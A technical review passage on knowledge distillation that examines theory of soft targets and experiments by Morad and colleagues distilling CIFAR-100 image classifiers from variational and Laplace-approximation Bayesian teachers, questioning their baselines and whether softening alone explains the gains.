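The remaining assumption, that the student can output the true probabilities, is awkward for a method used mainly to train small networks. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) drop it in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*. They study generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, and let the student see only some of the teacher's input variables. The teacher has the best possible weights, and its prediction equals the true average of the label given the full input.

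Distillation and labels then lead the student to the same solution, but the gradient noise differs. Suppose the true probability for some input is 0.7 and the best student, which lacks a relevant variable, predicts 0.6. The mean squared difference between prediction and target is 0.22 with labels and 0.01 with the teacher's 0.7 as the target. The reduction of 0.21 is the variance of the label. The remaining 0.01 comes from the student's limitation, and no teacher can remove it without changing the solution. So the noise disappears completely, as in Theorem 1, only if the student is expressive enough, but a less expressive student can still get most of the benefit. The benefit increases with the variance of the labels and is negligible where they are nearly deterministic.

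Xie and colleagues let the learning rate shrink and average the weights over the whole run, so there is no permanent noise term. Both students arrive at the same point, but the distilled one has less random error along the way. They conclude that distillation speeds up optimisation but does not improve the final model's generalisation. They cite 2025 experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which, given enough data, a student with an optimally chosen teacher did not outperform the same model trained directly on labels.

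That seems to conflict with the small-sample gains of Menon and colleagues, but the two teachers have different information. A teacher with the true probabilities knows something that the student's training labels do not contain. Xie and colleagues also analyse a teacher that has been fitted to the same finite dataset as the student. At the teacher's optimum, its errors $y_i - \hat y_i$ on the training labels are uncorrelated with every input variable it uses:

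$$\sum_i x_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i) = 0$$

The student's variables are among them. Replacing each label $y_i$ with the teacher's prediction $\hat y_i$ therefore doesn't change the sum of the student's gradients at any weights, so the student's solution stays the same. In this model, a teacher that learned from the student's own data can only speed up training.

That identity need not hold for neural networks, because a large network may extract more from the same labels than a small one can. It still affects how to interpret the five-class experiment. A target with $\varepsilon = 5$ contained as much information as six labels per point, and Morad and colleagues could provide it because they knew the true class probabilities. A Bayesian teacher that trains on the same images as its student has only one label per image, so the rest of the information has to come from its prior, its architecture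 and the averaging over weights.

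## Variational teachers for image classifiers

With real photographs, an experimenter can't check a teacher's targets against the Bayes class probabilities, so the practical test is whether the teacher's students perform better. Morad and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-100, mainly with teachers they trained by variational inference.

### How a variational teacher learns its weights

Each weight of a variational teacher has a trainable mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Each forward pass uses $w = m + s\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a new draw from a standard normal distribution. Since $w$ is differentiable in $m$ and $s$, gradient descent can adjust both.

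Morad and colleagues used Bayesianize, a software library from Microsoft that swaps the layers of an existing network for Gaussian ones. Its training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the labels plus the divergence from the prior:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y, q_w) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{\text{weights}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(m, s^2)\,\Vert\,\text{prior}\big)$$

Here $q_w$ is the prediction with the weights just drawn, $N$ is the number of training images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With independent Gaussians and the library's default prior, a standard normal distribution, one weight contributes

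$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1) - \ln s$$

The cross-entropy term pushes $s$ down because random weights worsen the fit, while the penalty pushes it up. For a weight with mean zero, the penalty falls from 8.7 at $s = 0.0001$, the library's starting value, to 1.8 at $s = 0.1$. The distribution of a weight that strongly affects the fit therefore stays narrow, while that of a weight with little effect moves towards the prior.

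Summed over the about 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, the penalty at the starting spread is around 1,900 per training image, while guessing uniformly among 100 classes gives a cross-entropy of only 4.6. This is one reason to phase the penalty in gradually, which is called annealing. In the library's example run, $\beta$ is zero for 100 epochs and then rises linearly over the next 50. Morad and colleagues adopted the same schedule and trained for 200 epochs, so the penalty was at full strength for the last 50. During the first half of training, nothing rewards a wide spread, and the teacher learns much as an ordinary network would.

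Morad and colleagues call the added term a negative log-likelihood, presumably a slip for the divergence. They also say they used the library's default configuration, but the library offers several, so it is unclear which one they used. Some give every weight its own independent Gaussian, while others place the Gaussians over a small matrix from which the software generates a layer's weights.

To produce a soft target, the finished teacher processes the image ten times, and the software averages the ten probability vectors.

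### Twelve pairs and six settings

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Morad and colleagues chose 12 teacher-student pairs from three families of network. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, ResNets add shortcuts that skip layers, and wide ResNets (WRN) vary in both depth and width. For example, WRN-40-2 has 40 layers and twice the basic width. The teacher and student come from the same family in six of the 12 pairs.

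Each pair had six kinds of teacher: the deterministic teacher, the variational teacher, a Laplace version of the deterministic teacher, a version with test-time augmentation, and two deterministic teachers with other training losses. The student was always the same ordinary network, trained the same way with Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The theorems on gradient noise are about plain SGD, and Morad and colleagues wanted to see whether the benefits carry over to Adam.

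The experiments covered six settings of the distillation weight $\lambda$ and the teacher and student temperatures. In five of them the student learned only from the teacher ($\lambda = 1$), with (teacher, student) temperatures of (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4), (2, 1) and (4, 1). The sixth was the usual recipe of Hinton and colleagues, with $\lambda = 0.474$ and both temperatures at 4. Five students were trained per setting from different random seeds, and the reported results are for the setting with the best average accuracy.

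The paper describes a training set and a test set but no validation set, so the best setting was apparently chosen using the test images. That makes the reported accuracies slightly too high for every kind of teacher, but it doesn't obviously favour the variational ones.

### Every student improved

All 12 students of variational teachers were more accurate than their counterparts with deterministic teachers. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points.

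| Teacher → student | Labels only | Deterministic teacher | Variational teacher | Student's gain | Teacher's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 73.23 | 75.92 | 76.92 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 73.23 | 76.26 | 77.27 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-34 | 73.61 | 76.82 | 77.63 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 67.70 | 70.80 | 72.94 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | 65.03 | 68.92 | 70.77 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
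| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 73.52 | 76.08 | 77.61 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 → WRN-40-2 | 70.76 | 73.79 | 75.82 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-8 | 73.52 | 75.66 | 77.27 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| VGG-13 → ResNet-18 | 73.23 | 76.36 | 77.41 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| VGG-13 → WRN-40-1 | 65.03 | 67.90 | 71.37 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 → WRN-16-2 | 67.70 | 69.36 | 73.63 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| VGG-13 → WRN-40-2 | 70.76 | 73.71 | 75.45 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

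The gains range from 0.81 to 4.27 points and average about 1.9. Even the smallest, for the ResNet-34 students, is unlikely to be due to chance. These students scored 76.82 with the deterministic teacher, with a spread of 0.27 across runs, and 77.63 with the variational one, with a spread of 0.10.

In their slides, Morad and colleagues highlight the pair ResNet-50 → WRN-16-2, where the variational teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the deterministic one, but its student was 4.27 points more accurate. In nine of the 12 pairs, the variational teacher was less than 0.3 points better, but the students gained about 1.9 points on average. The students' gains therefore came mostly from something other than better top-class predictions by the teachers.

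The size of the gain depended a good deal on the student. Wide ResNet students gained 2.6 points on average, the others 1.2.

### Less data and a harder dataset

In another experiment, the teacher was always a VGG-13 trained on the whole dataset, but the student trained on only a fraction of the images in each class. With 5% of the data, or 25 images per class, a VGG-8 student reached 41.57% accuracy with the deterministic teacher and 52.45% with the variational one.

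| Share of training images (VGG-8 student) | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic teacher | 41.57 | 54.23 | 61.28 | 66.65 | 69.50 | 72.38 |
| Variational teacher | 52.45 | 63.07 | 67.97 | 71.44 | 73.42 | 75.33 |

A student trained on 35% of the images with the variational teacher beat one trained on 50% with the deterministic teacher. ResNet-18 and WRN-40-2 students also gained more from the variational teacher the less data they had, up to 5.3 and 10.2 points respectively. For WRN-40-1 students, the gain peaked at 9.6 points with 10% of the images.

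The theory of soft targets predicts this direction, since a student with few labels depends more on what each target contains. But some of the gap may come from the training schedule. Morad and colleagues kept the same hyperparameters, so 200 epochs gave 5,000 updates with 2,500 images and 100,000 with the full dataset. Targets that a student can learn from quickly would have an advantage in the shorter run that they might lose in a longer one.

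The experiments on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, paired a ResNet-34 teacher with two students. The ResNet-18 student's accuracy improved from 62.40% to 64.77%, and the WRN-16-2 student's from 55.62% to 56.83%. The variational teacher itself was 0.9 points more accurate than the deterministic one. So the result holds beyond CIFAR-100, though the images and networks are still small.

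### Other distillation losses

Other researchers have tried to improve distillation by changing the loss rather than the teacher. Morad and colleagues combined their teachers with three such losses. DIST encourages correlation between the student's and teacher's predictions, both across the classes for one image and across the images for one class. DKD splits the usual loss into one part for the labelled class and one for the other classes, and weights them separately. WTTM, from Zheng and Yang, applies a temperature only to the teacher and gives each image its own weight.

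Averaging their results over the 12 pairs gives:

| Loss | Deterministic teacher | Variational teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 73.5 | 75.3 | 1.9 |
| DIST | 73.1 | 75.1 | 2.0 |
| DKD | 73.6 | 75.6 | 2.0 |
| WTTM | 74.8 | 75.2 | 0.4 |

Variational teachers improved the student in every pair with DIST and DKD, but not with WTTM. With WTTM, the gain was 0.05 points or less in three pairs, and the variational teacher's student was 0.07 points worse for VGG-13 → WRN-40-2 and 1.59 points worse for VGG-13 → WRN-40-1. These figures don't support Morad and colleagues' claim that variational teachers consistently help with all three losses.

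With the WTTM loss, a deterministic teacher achieved about three quarters of the average improvement that a variational teacher achieved with standard distillation. For ResNet-50 → WRN-16-2, the pair with the largest gain, the deterministic teacher's student reached 73.82% with WTTM, compared with 73.63% for the variational teacher's student under the standard loss. WTTM softens the teacher's probabilities by raising them to a power, which has the same effect as a temperature. The exponents were 0.3 for ResNet teachers and 0.1 for the others, equivalent to temperatures of about 3 and 10.

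The variational teachers may have been at a disadvantage, because the exponents and weights were the ones Zheng and Yang recommend, presumably for deterministic teachers. Settings that suit an overconfident teacher may flatten a softer teacher's predictions too much. Tuning WTTM for variational teachers might recover part of the gain.

### Steadier accuracy late in training

Morad and colleagues measured stability by how much each student's test accuracy varied over the last 50 epochs. For each run, they computed the standard deviation and the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, then averaged each measure over five runs. On these measures, the students of variational teachers fluctuated less than those of deterministic teachers. The fluctuations were 30% smaller with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, and 10% to 30% smaller in a separate experiment with two VGG-13 pairs.

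Gradient noise would cause such fluctuations, but so would other things. Each student also used its own best setting, so the comparison doesn't hold everything else fixed. In the pair with the 30% reduction, the deterministic teacher's student did best with the teacher's targets alone, while the variational teacher's student did best with a blend that gave the labels slightly more than half the weight. The labels would likely add noise, so this difference probably put the variational teacher at a disadvantage, which makes the reduction more convincing.

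As the example of the overconfident teacher showed, though, a smooth curve doesn't mean that the student is converging to better probabilities. The extra stability is also only modestly useful, because it just makes the final accuracy depend a little less on the epoch in which training stops.

### Why one sample is nearly enough

Ten teacher passes per image add a lot of computation to distillation, but the extra passes barely improve the student. In the test of sample numbers described earlier, going from one pass to 12 raised the teacher's accuracy by up to 6 points and the student's by at most about 0.4 points.

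The student averages over the teacher's draws across epochs. With one teacher pass per image in each of 200 epochs, it trains on 200 different draws for every image. One pass per image in each epoch is therefore usually enough to distil a variational teacher, which is no more than a deterministic teacher needs.

A VGG-13 teacher with a single draw of weights has an accuracy of about 69% by these figures, roughly 5 points below the deterministic VGG-13. Its student was still better than the deterministic teacher's student. However, the experiment used a temperature of 1 throughout, the setting in which deterministic teachers do worst.

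The number of passes also had no visible effect on the fluctuations in accuracy, which is a difficulty for the theory. Averaging 12 draws cuts the variance of the sampling noise to a twelfth, and the theorems describe this kind of zero-mean noise. If it were an important source of gradient noise, the students with more passes should have had steadier curves. The sampling noise is probably small compared with the other noise in training, and the steadier curves probably come from the average target itself. Morad and colleagues do distinguish between the noise from sampling weights and the error in the teacher's probabilities, and they expect the error to be what matters.

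### Where the gain comes from

For the two pairs with a WRN-40-2 teacher, the simplest explanation is that the teacher was better. Variational training raised its accuracy from 70.97% to 74.27%, and its students gained less than it did. A jump of that size suggests that the deterministic version was poorly trained, and other results bear this out. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, give 75.61% for an ordinary WRN-40-2 on the same dataset. Three pairs appear in both papers:

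| | WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | VGG-13 → VGG-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, Morad et al. | 67.70 | 65.03 | 73.52 |
| Labels only, Kim et al. | 73.26 | 71.98 | 70.36 |
| Deterministic teacher, Morad et al. | 70.80 | 68.92 | 76.08 |
| Deterministic teacher, Kim et al. | 75.33 | 73.43 | 73.96 |
| Variational teacher, Morad et al. | 72.94 | 70.77 | 77.61 |

Kim and colleagues trained a WRN-40-1 on labels alone, and it was more accurate than any WRN-40-1 that Morad and colleagues trained, whatever the teacher or loss. The best WRN-40-1 from Morad and colleagues reached 71.86%, with a variational teacher and DKD. The results for the WRN-16-2 are mixed. Kim and colleagues got 73.26% from labels alone, which is between the 72.94% that Morad and colleagues got with a variational WRN-40-2 teacher and the 73.63% they got with a variational ResNet-50. With an ordinary teacher and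 ordinary distillation, Kim and colleagues got 75.33%.

Kim and colleagues trained with SGD and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and augmented the training images with random crops and flips. Morad and colleagues used Adam and mention neither weight decay nor augmentation during training. A network with little regularization has more to gain from soft targets. The variational teacher also gets some regularization that the deterministic teacher lacks, because the prior pulls its weights towards zero and randomly sampling them keeps it from relying on their exact values. These differences in regularization probably help explain why the largest gains went to wide ResNet students, whose accuracy was furthest below what others get.

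However, weak baselines can't fully explain the gains. The VGG-8 in this experiment was 3 points better than the one in the paper by Kim and colleagues (the architectures may have differed slightly), and the two VGG-13 teachers were within 0.2 points of each other. The student still gained 1.5 points from variational training.

The detailed results for each setting point to another cause. These are averages over the 12 pairs, in per cent:

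| What the student learned from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.6 |
| Deterministic teacher, all temperatures 1 | 70.8 |
| Deterministic teacher, best setting | 73.5 |
| Variational teacher, all temperatures 1 | 73.6 |
| Variational teacher, best setting | 75.3 |

At a temperature of 1, students of deterministic teachers did no better than students trained on the labels, give or take half a point in each pair. This is probably due to the overfitting that Dao and colleagues warned of, which makes a teacher's targets on its own training images practically one-hot. A variational teacher is less prone to this because its weights change with every pass, so its targets remain informative without a higher temperature. Raising the temperature to 4 amplifies the information left in a deterministic teacher's small probabilities, and its students then do as well on average as those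 of a variational teacher at a temperature of 1.

A gap of 1.9 points remains when both kinds of teacher have their best setting. Every deterministic teacher did best at a temperature of 4, the highest in the grid, so a higher one might have been better. Morad and colleagues checked this for three pairs with teacher temperatures up to 9, and the variational teacher's student was ahead at every combination. WTTM, which combines a higher temperature with a weight for each image, nearly closed the gap on average.

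Morad and colleagues attribute the gain to Bayesian networks' better-calibrated probabilities, which they argue bring the teacher's targets closer to the truth. They cite earlier work for the better calibration but do not measure it on their own networks. For the image experiments, they report only accuracy and its fluctuations, not calibration error, negative log-likelihood or Brier score for any teacher or student. These experiments therefore cannot show that better-calibrated teachers produced the better students, or that the students' own probabilities improved.

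Their indirect evidence is that a student's accuracy depends less on temperature when its teacher is variational. Over the whole range of temperatures, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student varied by 3.32 points with a deterministic ResNet-50 teacher and by 1.07 points with a variational one. But any teacher with soft outputs would reduce this sensitivity, even if those outputs did not match the true class probabilities. The variational teachers were also not soft enough for their students. None of the 12 did best at a temperature of 1, and choosing the best setting added 1.8 points on average. According to the bound of Menon and colleagues, softening the teachers' probabilities further should have helped little if they had been close to the true ones on the training images.

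One control would separate the effect of averaging over the posterior from the effect of how the teacher was trained. An experimenter could take the trained variational teacher, fix every weight at its mean and distil from that single network. It would share the sampled teacher's prior, training noise and annealing, but make only one prediction per image. If its students did as well as those of the sampled teacher, the benefit would come from regularization, and a deterministic teacher with good weight decay and augmentation could probably match it. If they did worse, the benefit would come from averaging over weights. Morad and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would be most informative with baselines as strong as those of Kim and colleagues and a stronger variational method, such as IVON. Shen and colleagues published this optimizer in 2024, and it learns a Gaussian for each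 weight with about as much computation as Adam.

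## Laplace teachers made from finished networks

A Laplace teacher averages over weights whose mean is the deterministic teacher, so comparing this averaging with fixing the weights at their mean doesn't require training another teacher. Both teachers come from the same training run, so better regularization during that run can't explain a difference between their students.

### From trained weights to probabilities

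Morad and colleagues made their Laplace teachers with the software library that accompanies *Laplace Redux* (2021) by Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues. They followed its default four-step recipe, which does not retrain the network.

The first step keeps the trained weights as the mean. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, often plus a weight-decay penalty. Up to a constant, this loss is the negative log posterior, with weight decay acting as a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the trained weights are at a peak of the posterior. Only the last layer gets a distribution, while the earlier layers, which turn an image into a feature vector $\phi$, stay fixed. Daxberger and colleagues found that for a finished network this takes much less computation than treating all layers as uncertain, and usually performs better.

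The second step measures the curvature of the loss. In a ResNet-18 for 100 classes, the last layer connects 512 features to 100 logits, so it has 51,200 weights and a matrix of second derivatives with 2.6 billion entries. Each training image contributes

$$\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big) \otimes \phi\phi^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the network's own probability vector. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The Kronecker-factored approximation averages the two matrices separately over the training set and then takes the product of the averages, as if features and probabilities were independent. That leaves a 100 × 100 matrix and a 512 × 512 matrix, or about 272,000 numbers. A diagonal approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights, is cheaper still, but Daxberger and colleagues found it significantly worse.

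This expression depends on how certain the network is, but not on the label. With two classes, the first matrix reduces to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. If a network is nearly certain about all its training images, its loss is almost flat around the trained weights, so the Gaussian is wide.

The third step sets the prior precision $\tau$, the inverse of the prior's variance. If $H$ is the curvature of the cross-entropy, the covariance of the weights is

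$$\Sigma = (H + \tau I)^{-1}$$

A very high precision shrinks the Gaussian onto the trained weights and brings back the deterministic teacher. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two-class networks, confidence falls with the precision, down to a limit that depends on the curvature. The precision therefore controls the overall amount of softening. Strictly, the weight decay used in training already fixes the precision, but people commonly retune it afterwards. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) calls this "uncertainty tuning", since the trained weights don't change.

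Morad and colleagues chose the precision that maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. In the Laplace approximation, the part of its logarithm that depends on $\tau$ is

$$-\frac{\tau}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\frac{\tau}{\tau + h_i}$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. The first term counts against a prior too narrow for the trained weights, and the second against a prior much wider than the posterior. At the best value,

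$$\tau\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \tau}$$

The right side is roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the weights. The Kronecker factors make the search fast. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the software can decompose each factor once, keep only the eigenvalues and then update the precision many times with little computation. The procedure needs no validation set, so it does not account for how the network behaves on new images. A network that has memorised its labels has small eigenvalues, which also lower $\tau$, so its Gaussian should be especially wide.

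In the fourth step, the Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over logits. The logits are linear in the last-layer weights, so this needs no further approximation. For two classes, the logit has its original value $z$ as its mean and a variance $v = \phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$. The prediction is the average of the logistic function $\sigma$ over this Gaussian, which has no exact formula. But the logistic curve closely resembles the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian, whose average does have one. Switching to that curve, averaging and switching back gives the probit approximation:

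$$P(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

| Logit variance $v$ | Divisor | Probability for a logit of 4 | Probability for a logit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.967 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.858 | 0.611 |

The divisor acts like a temperature that depends on the input. Like a deterministic teacher, a Laplace teacher of this kind needs only one pass per image and gives the same target in every epoch. Kristiadi and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation on CIFAR-100 in 23 seconds. Using it increased the time to predict the whole test set from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds.

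### A temperature for each image

With more than two classes, the logits have a covariance matrix. Kristiadi and colleagues show that with Kronecker factors this matrix has the form $s(x)\,U$, where $U$ is the same for every image and $s(x)$ is a number computed from the image's features. $s(x)$ is large when the feature vector is long or points in a direction that few training images share.

The 100-class version of the probit formula divides the logit of class $k$ by $\sqrt{1 + \pi\, s(x)\,U_{kk}/8}$. If every class had the same $U_{kk}$, the formula would divide all of an image's logits by the same temperature, leaving the order of the classes unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the decision stays the same with two classes, but with many classes it can change. For example, logits of 4.0 and 3.8 with variances of 2 and 1 become 2.99 and 3.22, which reverses their order. Such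 changes presumably explain why all four Laplace teachers of Morad and colleagues were 0.50 to 0.58 percentage points less accurate than the networks they came from.

The dependence on the input matters most far from the training data. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the network linear within each of many regions of the input space. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays within one region, where the logits grow in proportion. The network's confidence then approaches 100% even if the input is meaningless, and dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this.

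With a Gaussian over the last layer, the standard deviation of the logit grows in proportion as well. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that for two classes the confidence then has a limit below 1:

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma\big(|z(\delta x)|\big) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $z(\delta x)$ is the softened logit when the input is multiplied by $\delta$, $\mu$ is the vector of trained weights, and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance. If the features behind the logit of 4, with its variance of 10, become ten times as long, the logit rises to 40 and its variance to 1,000. The probability then rises only from 0.858 to 0.882, and it stays below 0.883 however long the features get. Dividing the logit by a fixed temperature of 2.22 also gives 0.858 for the original features, but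 it gives almost exactly 1 when they are ten times as long.

Their experiments included a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which is also one of the settings in Morad and colleagues. They compared the plain network, the same network with one temperature tuned on held-out images, and a last-layer Laplace approximation:

| Average confidence (%) on | Plain network | One tuned temperature | Last-layer Laplace |
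|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 test images | 81.2 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 53.5 | 49.2 | 42.7 |
| Noise images scaled up 2,000 times | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.9 |

A student trains on ordinary photographs, often the ones its teacher learned from, and never on the scaled noise that gave the dramatic result. On photographs, the Laplace approximation does little more than a temperature does. Kristiadi and colleagues measured how well confidence separates the CIFAR-100 test images from the house numbers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The plain network scored 78.8, the tuned temperature 79.2 and Laplace 80.4. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Daxberger and colleagues found that Laplace lowered the average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76.1% to 69.0% but raised the separation score only from 92.1 to 92.2, because it made the network less confident about nearly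 everything.

Calibration on CIFAR-100 is somewhat more favourable to Laplace. The expected calibration error was 8.1% for the plain network, 6.4% with temperature scaling and 4.8% with Laplace. Temperature scaling and Laplace tied at 3.6% on CIFAR-10, and temperature scaling did better on the house-number dataset. All these figures are for test images, and the probabilities on the training images, which become the student's targets, may not improve in the same way.

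### Better students from less accurate teachers

Morad and colleagues tested Laplace teachers in the same experimental design as the variational ones. At the best setting for each teacher, 11 of the 12 students improved on their deterministic counterparts, by up to 3.16 points and by 0.9 on average. The table shows these gains, followed by the gains at two settings in which the student learned only from the teacher, with the student temperature set to 1.

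| Teacher → student | Gain at best setting | Gain with no temperature | Gain at teacher temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | +0.38 | +1.56 | −1.92 |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | +0.43 | +2.32 | −1.52 |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-34 | −0.59 | +1.67 | −1.87 |
| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | +0.01 | +2.31 | −1.16 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-8 | +0.46 | +2.56 | −0.70 |
| VGG-13 → ResNet-18 | +0.06 | +2.40 | −1.79 |
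| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | +1.00 | +2.51 | +0.21 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | +1.12 | +3.80 | +1.12 |
| ResNet-50 → WRN-40-2 | +0.77 | +3.29 | +0.18 |
| VGG-13 → WRN-40-1 | +2.97 | +5.21 | +1.93 |
| ResNet-50 → WRN-16-2 | +3.16 | +4.82 | +1.94 |
| VGG-13 → WRN-40-2 | +0.69 | +3.27 | +0.05 |

Since every Laplace teacher was less accurate than its source, better top-class predictions can't explain any of these gains. The gains are therefore clearer evidence than the variational results, where the teachers were also more accurate. They also agree with Menon and colleagues' bound, which depends on the teacher's probabilities rather than its accuracy.

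At the best settings, however, wide ResNet students got nearly all the benefit, gaining 1.6 points on average. The ResNet and VGG students gained 0.1, and two of their five improvements are too small to distinguish from chance. As with the variational teachers, the students with the weakest baselines gained the most. Morad and colleagues report no figures on training stability for Laplace teachers.

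### How much of the gain is softening

The benefit depends heavily on temperature. Without temperature adjustment, all 12 students of Laplace teachers did better, by 3.0 points on average. Their average accuracy was 73.8%, slightly above the 73.6% for students of variational teachers. At this setting, a few seconds of work on a finished network therefore helped the student as much as a separate variational training run.

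At a teacher temperature of 4, the six ResNet and VGG students all did worse with the Laplace teacher than with the deterministic one, while the six wide ResNet students all did at least slightly better. The ResNet-18 pair is typical of the first group. With no temperature, the student reached 74.88% with the Laplace teacher and 73.32% with the deterministic one. With teacher and student both at a temperature of 4, it reached 73.78% and 75.91%, respectively.

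Averaging within each group of students shows what the temperature did (accuracy in per cent, student temperature 1, teacher's outputs only):

| Teacher temperature | ResNet and VGG students: deterministic | ResNet and VGG students: Laplace | Wide ResNet students: deterministic | Wide ResNet students: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 71.9 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 72.2 |
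| 4 | 76.1 | 74.6 | 70.7 | 71.7 |

The ResNet and VGG students did better with a temperature of 4 on the deterministic teacher than with the Laplace approximation (76.1% against 75.6%). For the wide ResNets, the Laplace teacher was better by more than one point. Over all 12 pairs, the temperature alone gave a gain of about 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the Laplace approximation alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from softening the teacher's predictions, which a temperature does without any posterior.

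The Laplace teacher's remaining lead with wide ResNets may also come from softer targets. If the Laplace correction amounted to one fixed temperature $T_L$ for all images and classes, the Laplace columns would continue the deterministic ones, with results for temperatures of $T_L$, $2T_L$ and $4T_L$. The figures fit this if $T_L$ is above 4. ResNet and VGG students would then do best at a temperature around 4, so the Laplace teacher would already be too soft for them. Wide ResNets would do best with softer targets than the deterministic teacher gave them in this experiment.

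Two other results suggest the same thing. Putting slightly more than half the weight on the labels sharpens the target. At temperature 4, this raised the ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 73.78% to 76.30% with the Laplace teacher but didn't change it with the deterministic teacher. A deterministic teacher with the WTTM loss, which also softens its outputs, gave better wide ResNet students than the Laplace teacher in all six pairs, by 0.36 to 1.30 points. WTTM also weights each image separately, so the improvement can't be credited to temperature alone.

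However, a divisor of 4 requires a large logit variance, about 38. Daxberger and colleagues found last-layer Laplace well calibrated on CIFAR-10, and such heavy softening would have made their networks badly underconfident. A variance this large is more plausible for networks that had memorised their labels, as the deterministic teachers here probably had. Another explanation for the losses at high temperature is that the Laplace correction divides each class's logit by its own factor and so distorts the ratios between the wrong classes. A higher temperature gives those ratios, and therefore the distortion, more influence on the student.

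### Few other experiments

Almost no one else appears to have distilled from a Laplace teacher, though several papers combine distillation with Bayesian methods or Laplace's method in other ways. Fang and colleagues review Bayesian knowledge distillation, in which an ordinary teacher's predictions define a prior, through a Dirichlet distribution, and the student has a posterior over its own weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses Laplace's method to approximate a normalising constant, so that training can learn how strongly to pull the student towards the teacher on each example. The teacher has no distribution over its weights. Huang applies the Laplace approximation directly to a small pre-trained model as a baseline, and gets better results from a distillation method designed for calibration.

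The case for Laplace teachers consequently depends on one set of experiments, with one dataset and one recipe for the approximation.

### An experiment with matched entropy

Morad and colleagues report neither the entropy of their teachers' predictions nor the variance of the logits, so readers cannot tell how soft the Laplace targets were. A fairly small experiment would settle whether anything beyond the targets' average softness matters.

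The experimenter would run the Laplace teacher on the training images and compute the average entropy of its predictions. Entropy rises with temperature, so a search can find the temperature at which the deterministic teacher has the same average. One group of students would then learn from the Laplace teacher and another from the matched deterministic teacher. Neither group would use labels or any further temperature scaling. If the two groups performed equally well, softening would explain the gain. If the Laplace students did better, the cause would have to be how the softening varies between images or between classes.

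Two more teachers could separate those possibilities. The first would use the same divisor for every class of a given image, which gives each image a single temperature and restores the original network's accuracy. The second would shuffle these temperatures at random among the training images, keeping their range but removing their connection to the network's uncertainty about each image. If the posterior provides useful information about individual images, the first teacher should produce better students than the second.

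Finding the best student would require a different test, because the matched temperature may suit neither kind of student. Each teacher's temperature should then be tuned separately, over a range that extends well beyond 4 for the deterministic teacher and below 1 for the Laplace teacher. Temperatures below 1 would sharpen the Laplace teacher's targets for the ResNet and VGG students.

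## Teachers without a posterior: temperature scaling and test-time augmentation

Temperature scaling is the obvious alternative to a posterior because it needs no training or extra forward passes and leaves the teacher's accuracy unchanged. Test-time augmentation, which averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of an image, and retraining with a different loss can also improve a teacher without a distribution over its weights. If these methods help students as much as Bayesian teachers do, the posterior is unnecessary.

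### Calibration error as a predictor

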